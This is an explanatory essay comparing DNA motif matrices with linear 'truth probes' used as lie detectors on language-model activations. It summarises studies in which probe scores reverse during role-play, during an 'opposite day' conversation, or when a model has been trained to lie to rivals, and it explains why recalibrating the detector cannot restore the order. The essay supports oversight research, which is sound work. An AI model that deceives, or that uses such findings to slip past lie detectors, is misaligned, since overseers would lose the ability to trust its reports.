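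Partner proteins can even remove the need for a motif. The blood-cell protein PU.1 can bind its own motif, where it may activate a gene, or it can attach to the protein GATA-1, where it may repress one. In the second case, the DNA need not contain a PU.1 motif, so a search for that motif can miss the site at any reasonable cutoff. *Insights gained from a comprehensive all-against-all transcription factor binding motif benchmarking study* tested matrices for human proteins against binding data from test tubes and cells. In some of the cell experiments, the best-performing matrix was for a protein unrelated to the one being tested, which suggests that the two proteins bind together.

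Biologists can add evidence about the surroundings without changing the matrix. Suppose a tenth of the genome is open, all bound sites lie in that tenth, and chance matches are spread evenly. Learning that a match is in open DNA then multiplies the odds that it is a bound site by ten, which adds 3.3 bits of evidence. The matrix score stays the same because it depends only on the site's letters, which don't change when the DNA opens or closes.

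### A fixed detector on changing activations

In a language model, researchers cannot separate the pattern from its surroundings this way. By the middle layers, the activation at a token contains information from earlier tokens. The same word therefore has different activations in different texts, while the probe's weights and cutoff stay fixed.

Some sensitivity to context is useful. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested truth probes on statements that followed premises. "The children are wet" should seem more likely after a premise about children playing in water, and the probes generally did respond to premises. But their scores often also changed after irrelevant text, such as unrelated sentences or random characters.

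Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the direction that separates true statements from false ones. They compared the direction for each statement with and without context, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers and closest together in the middle layers, and in later layers the angle between them stayed level or grew again. Context that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction more than context that agreed with it.

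### Opposite day

A probe for truth can still be useful after the direction that represents truth changes, as long as true statements still score higher than false ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where false statements scored higher than true ones.

They used yes/no questions, mainly with the language model Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse its correct answer, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and simple facts about the model. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

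Lampinen and colleagues gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether the answer was factual. To summarise the results, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. A positive margin means factual answers score higher overall.

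The simplest test used a short conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples with reversed answers followed. A probe trained without this conversation separated the answers cleanly at the start, less well after the announcement, and in reverse after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen3 14B.

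The probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in an empty prompt is also the factual answer. For their other experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained the probe on generic questions in both an empty prompt and the opposite-day conversation. A direction that tracked only the requested answer would fail on half of these examples.

### Conversations that reverse the score

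They then tested the new probe in two longer conversations. One was a published discussion with a chatbot about its consciousness. In the other, the chatbot praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, so the team replayed them as if it had.

The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed similarly, as the accuracy table shows.

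| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

A lie detector based on this probe would miss the false answers about chakras because the probe would score them as factual. The detector could still pass a check on general facts in the same conversation.

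The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because the factual answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. The evidence covers only a few conversations, but the reversal appeared in nearly all layers where the probe worked on generic questions, starting about a third of the way through the model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

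The margin also changed in a similar way when Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on replaying another model's words. The margin hardly moved after Gemma's turn contained a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

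The team also tested steering, adding a direction to the activations to change what a model does. They used a direction from the token before the answer that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding it made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras in an empty prompt, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. This direction comes from a different token than the factuality probe, so the experiment does not show that the factuality direction causes the answers.

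### What the probe measured

One explanation for the reversal is that the probe never measured factuality. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can happen in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report to an ally, while giving the other value to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer ranks the truth backwards.

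Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied to rivals in every test. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the value. However, the second probe was trained on about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the value from the prompt.

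This game has the same structure as the AT/TA example. The true value is 1 if the required answer is 1 and the listener is an ally, or if the required answer is 0 and the listener is a rival. No linear probe could compute this from the answer and the listener alone, so the probe trained on both kinds of conversation must have used other information in the activation.

Jayabahu's argument accounts well for the first opposite-day result but does not directly explain the longer conversations, because the training data for the probe used there separated the factual answer from the requested one. But the data did not separate the truth from what the current speaker seems to believe. Someone playing opposite day is only pretending, whereas the chatbot in the chakras conversation makes its claims sincerely. A probe that tracked the speaker's apparent belief would fit both training conditions and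 still reverse in that conversation.

A truth probe could also track whether the model sticks to its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to short questions and left it unchanged for later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model repeated a wrong answer or switched to the correct one. Tran found some support for this pattern in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold on new questions in four other models, so it is unlikely to be a general explanation.

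### Roles and rotating directions

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model adopts a role. When they gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The margin partly recovered in the chakras conversation when they added a final exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier replies. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would be unlikely to reverse so quickly. The weak effect of stories is also consistent with adopting a role, since a narrator does not have to believe the story.

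Other experiments suggest that a role alone is not enough. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people and scored claims that were accepted in their time but are false today. The average false statement scores 0 on their scale, and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05, even though the model identified itself as the character in 98% of tests. Assigning a role in the prompt also left these claims scoring close to other false statements.

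The same measure detected a larger change in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. After this training, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities scored 0.28 higher.

Unlike a prompt that only describes a character, the conversations that reversed Gemma's scores included earlier statements by the chatbot on the disputed topic. Those statements may matter as much as the role, but the two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them cannot show whether this is true.

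A third possibility is that the direction for truth moves. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the average activations for true and false statements when Llama-3.1-8B was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. The truth directions under the two instructions were nearly parallel in the layers where true and false first separated, then turned until they were almost opposite in later layers. The same happened when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion. Directions for left and right also diverged when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

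However, directions like these can appear to rotate even if the model's representation of truth stays still. Suppose an activation contains two parts:

x = t·u + a·v

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is 1 if the model is about to answer "True" and −1 if it is about to answer "False". When the model is honest, a = t, and the difference between the averages points along u + v. When it lies, a = −t, and the difference points along u − v. If u and v are at right angles, the cosine between these two directions is

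(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

The cosine is close to 1 in early layers, where v is short. It falls to −0.8 if v grows to three times the length of u in later layers, even though u has not changed.

Yang and colleagues found that copying the activity of a few attention heads from the lying run into the honest run changed both the answers and the rotation. They conclude only that the lying and the rotation share a cause. The two-part model also predicts that both would change, since a change in the answer changes *a*.

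Jayabahu gives another reason to be careful about directions computed separately for each condition. In Llama-3.1-8B, retraining the ally probe for each of 14 versions of the system prompt gave AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, trained on a separate version and left unchanged, gave AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across all 14.

Role-playing and a probe that measures the wrong thing can both be correct explanations, because a role can change the property that the probe tracks. Together they explain most of the evidence without assuming that the truth direction moves, but they do not rule that out.

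### What training on varied contexts repaired

Training on opposite-day examples stopped the probe from depending on the requested answer to generic questions, but the reversals in the longer conversations were about as large as with the original probe.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had more success with similar training. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and tested whether probes still ranked true answers above false ones. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, a character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the model is free to disagree. In another, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it.

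They trained their new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer. The table shows AUCs for Gemma 3 27B. In the first column of results, true answers follow an ordinary prompt and false ones follow a character's prompt. In the second, both follow the character's prompt, so the prompt doesn't indicate which answers are true.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Private belief | Formatting |
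|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Simple statements and demands for wrong answers | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.601 | 0.000 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The probe trained on instructions to be honest or untruthful did best when the prompts differed, but it ranked most answers backwards when the prompts were the same. Training that separated truth from obedience prevented this. Training on paired true and false replies to the same prompt worked about as well on this model, but that probe did worse on the formatting test in the two other models.

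Some probes still failed. With the same character prompt, in which Gemma 3 27B played a wizard from the Harry Potter books, the new probe's AUC was only 0.693. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on asking the model whether it had lied had AUCs of at least 0.99 on all the tests for conflicting properties, but only 0.171 with that prompt. Researchers therefore cannot assume they have found every property that a probe might confuse with truth.

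The new probe's scores kept their order on the same model where Lampinen and colleagues saw scores reverse. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and left long conversations, where models drift into a character gradually, to future work.

### Why a new cutoff or a longer window cannot restore the order

A probe's score is φ = w·x + c, so the margin for one question is

φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) = w·(x⁺ − x⁻)

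The constant c cancels out. Resetting the cutoff can correct for scores that have all shifted together on new data, but it cannot make a negative margin positive.

A longer window can make the problem worse. Suppose tokens in false claims score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than tokens in true claims, and token scores vary independently. Under the Gaussian model, a single token gives an AUC of 0.36. Averaging 16 tokens reduces the noise but leaves the order reversed, so the AUC falls to 0.08. Extending the window to include tokens from before the reversal would add correctly ordered scores, but those scores would belong to other claims.

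Reversing the probe's weights would correct the answers about chakras but make those about general facts in the same conversation wrong. The detector would have to reverse the weights only in some contexts, for example with a term r × (w·x), where r is 1 in ordinary contexts and −1 in reversed ones. Like a pair term in a motif, this makes the effect of one measurement depend on another. Estimating r would require labelled examples from both kinds of context. An SAE with a memory might carry information about the context forward, but a linear probe on its features could only add that information to the score, not use it to change the sign of the other weights.
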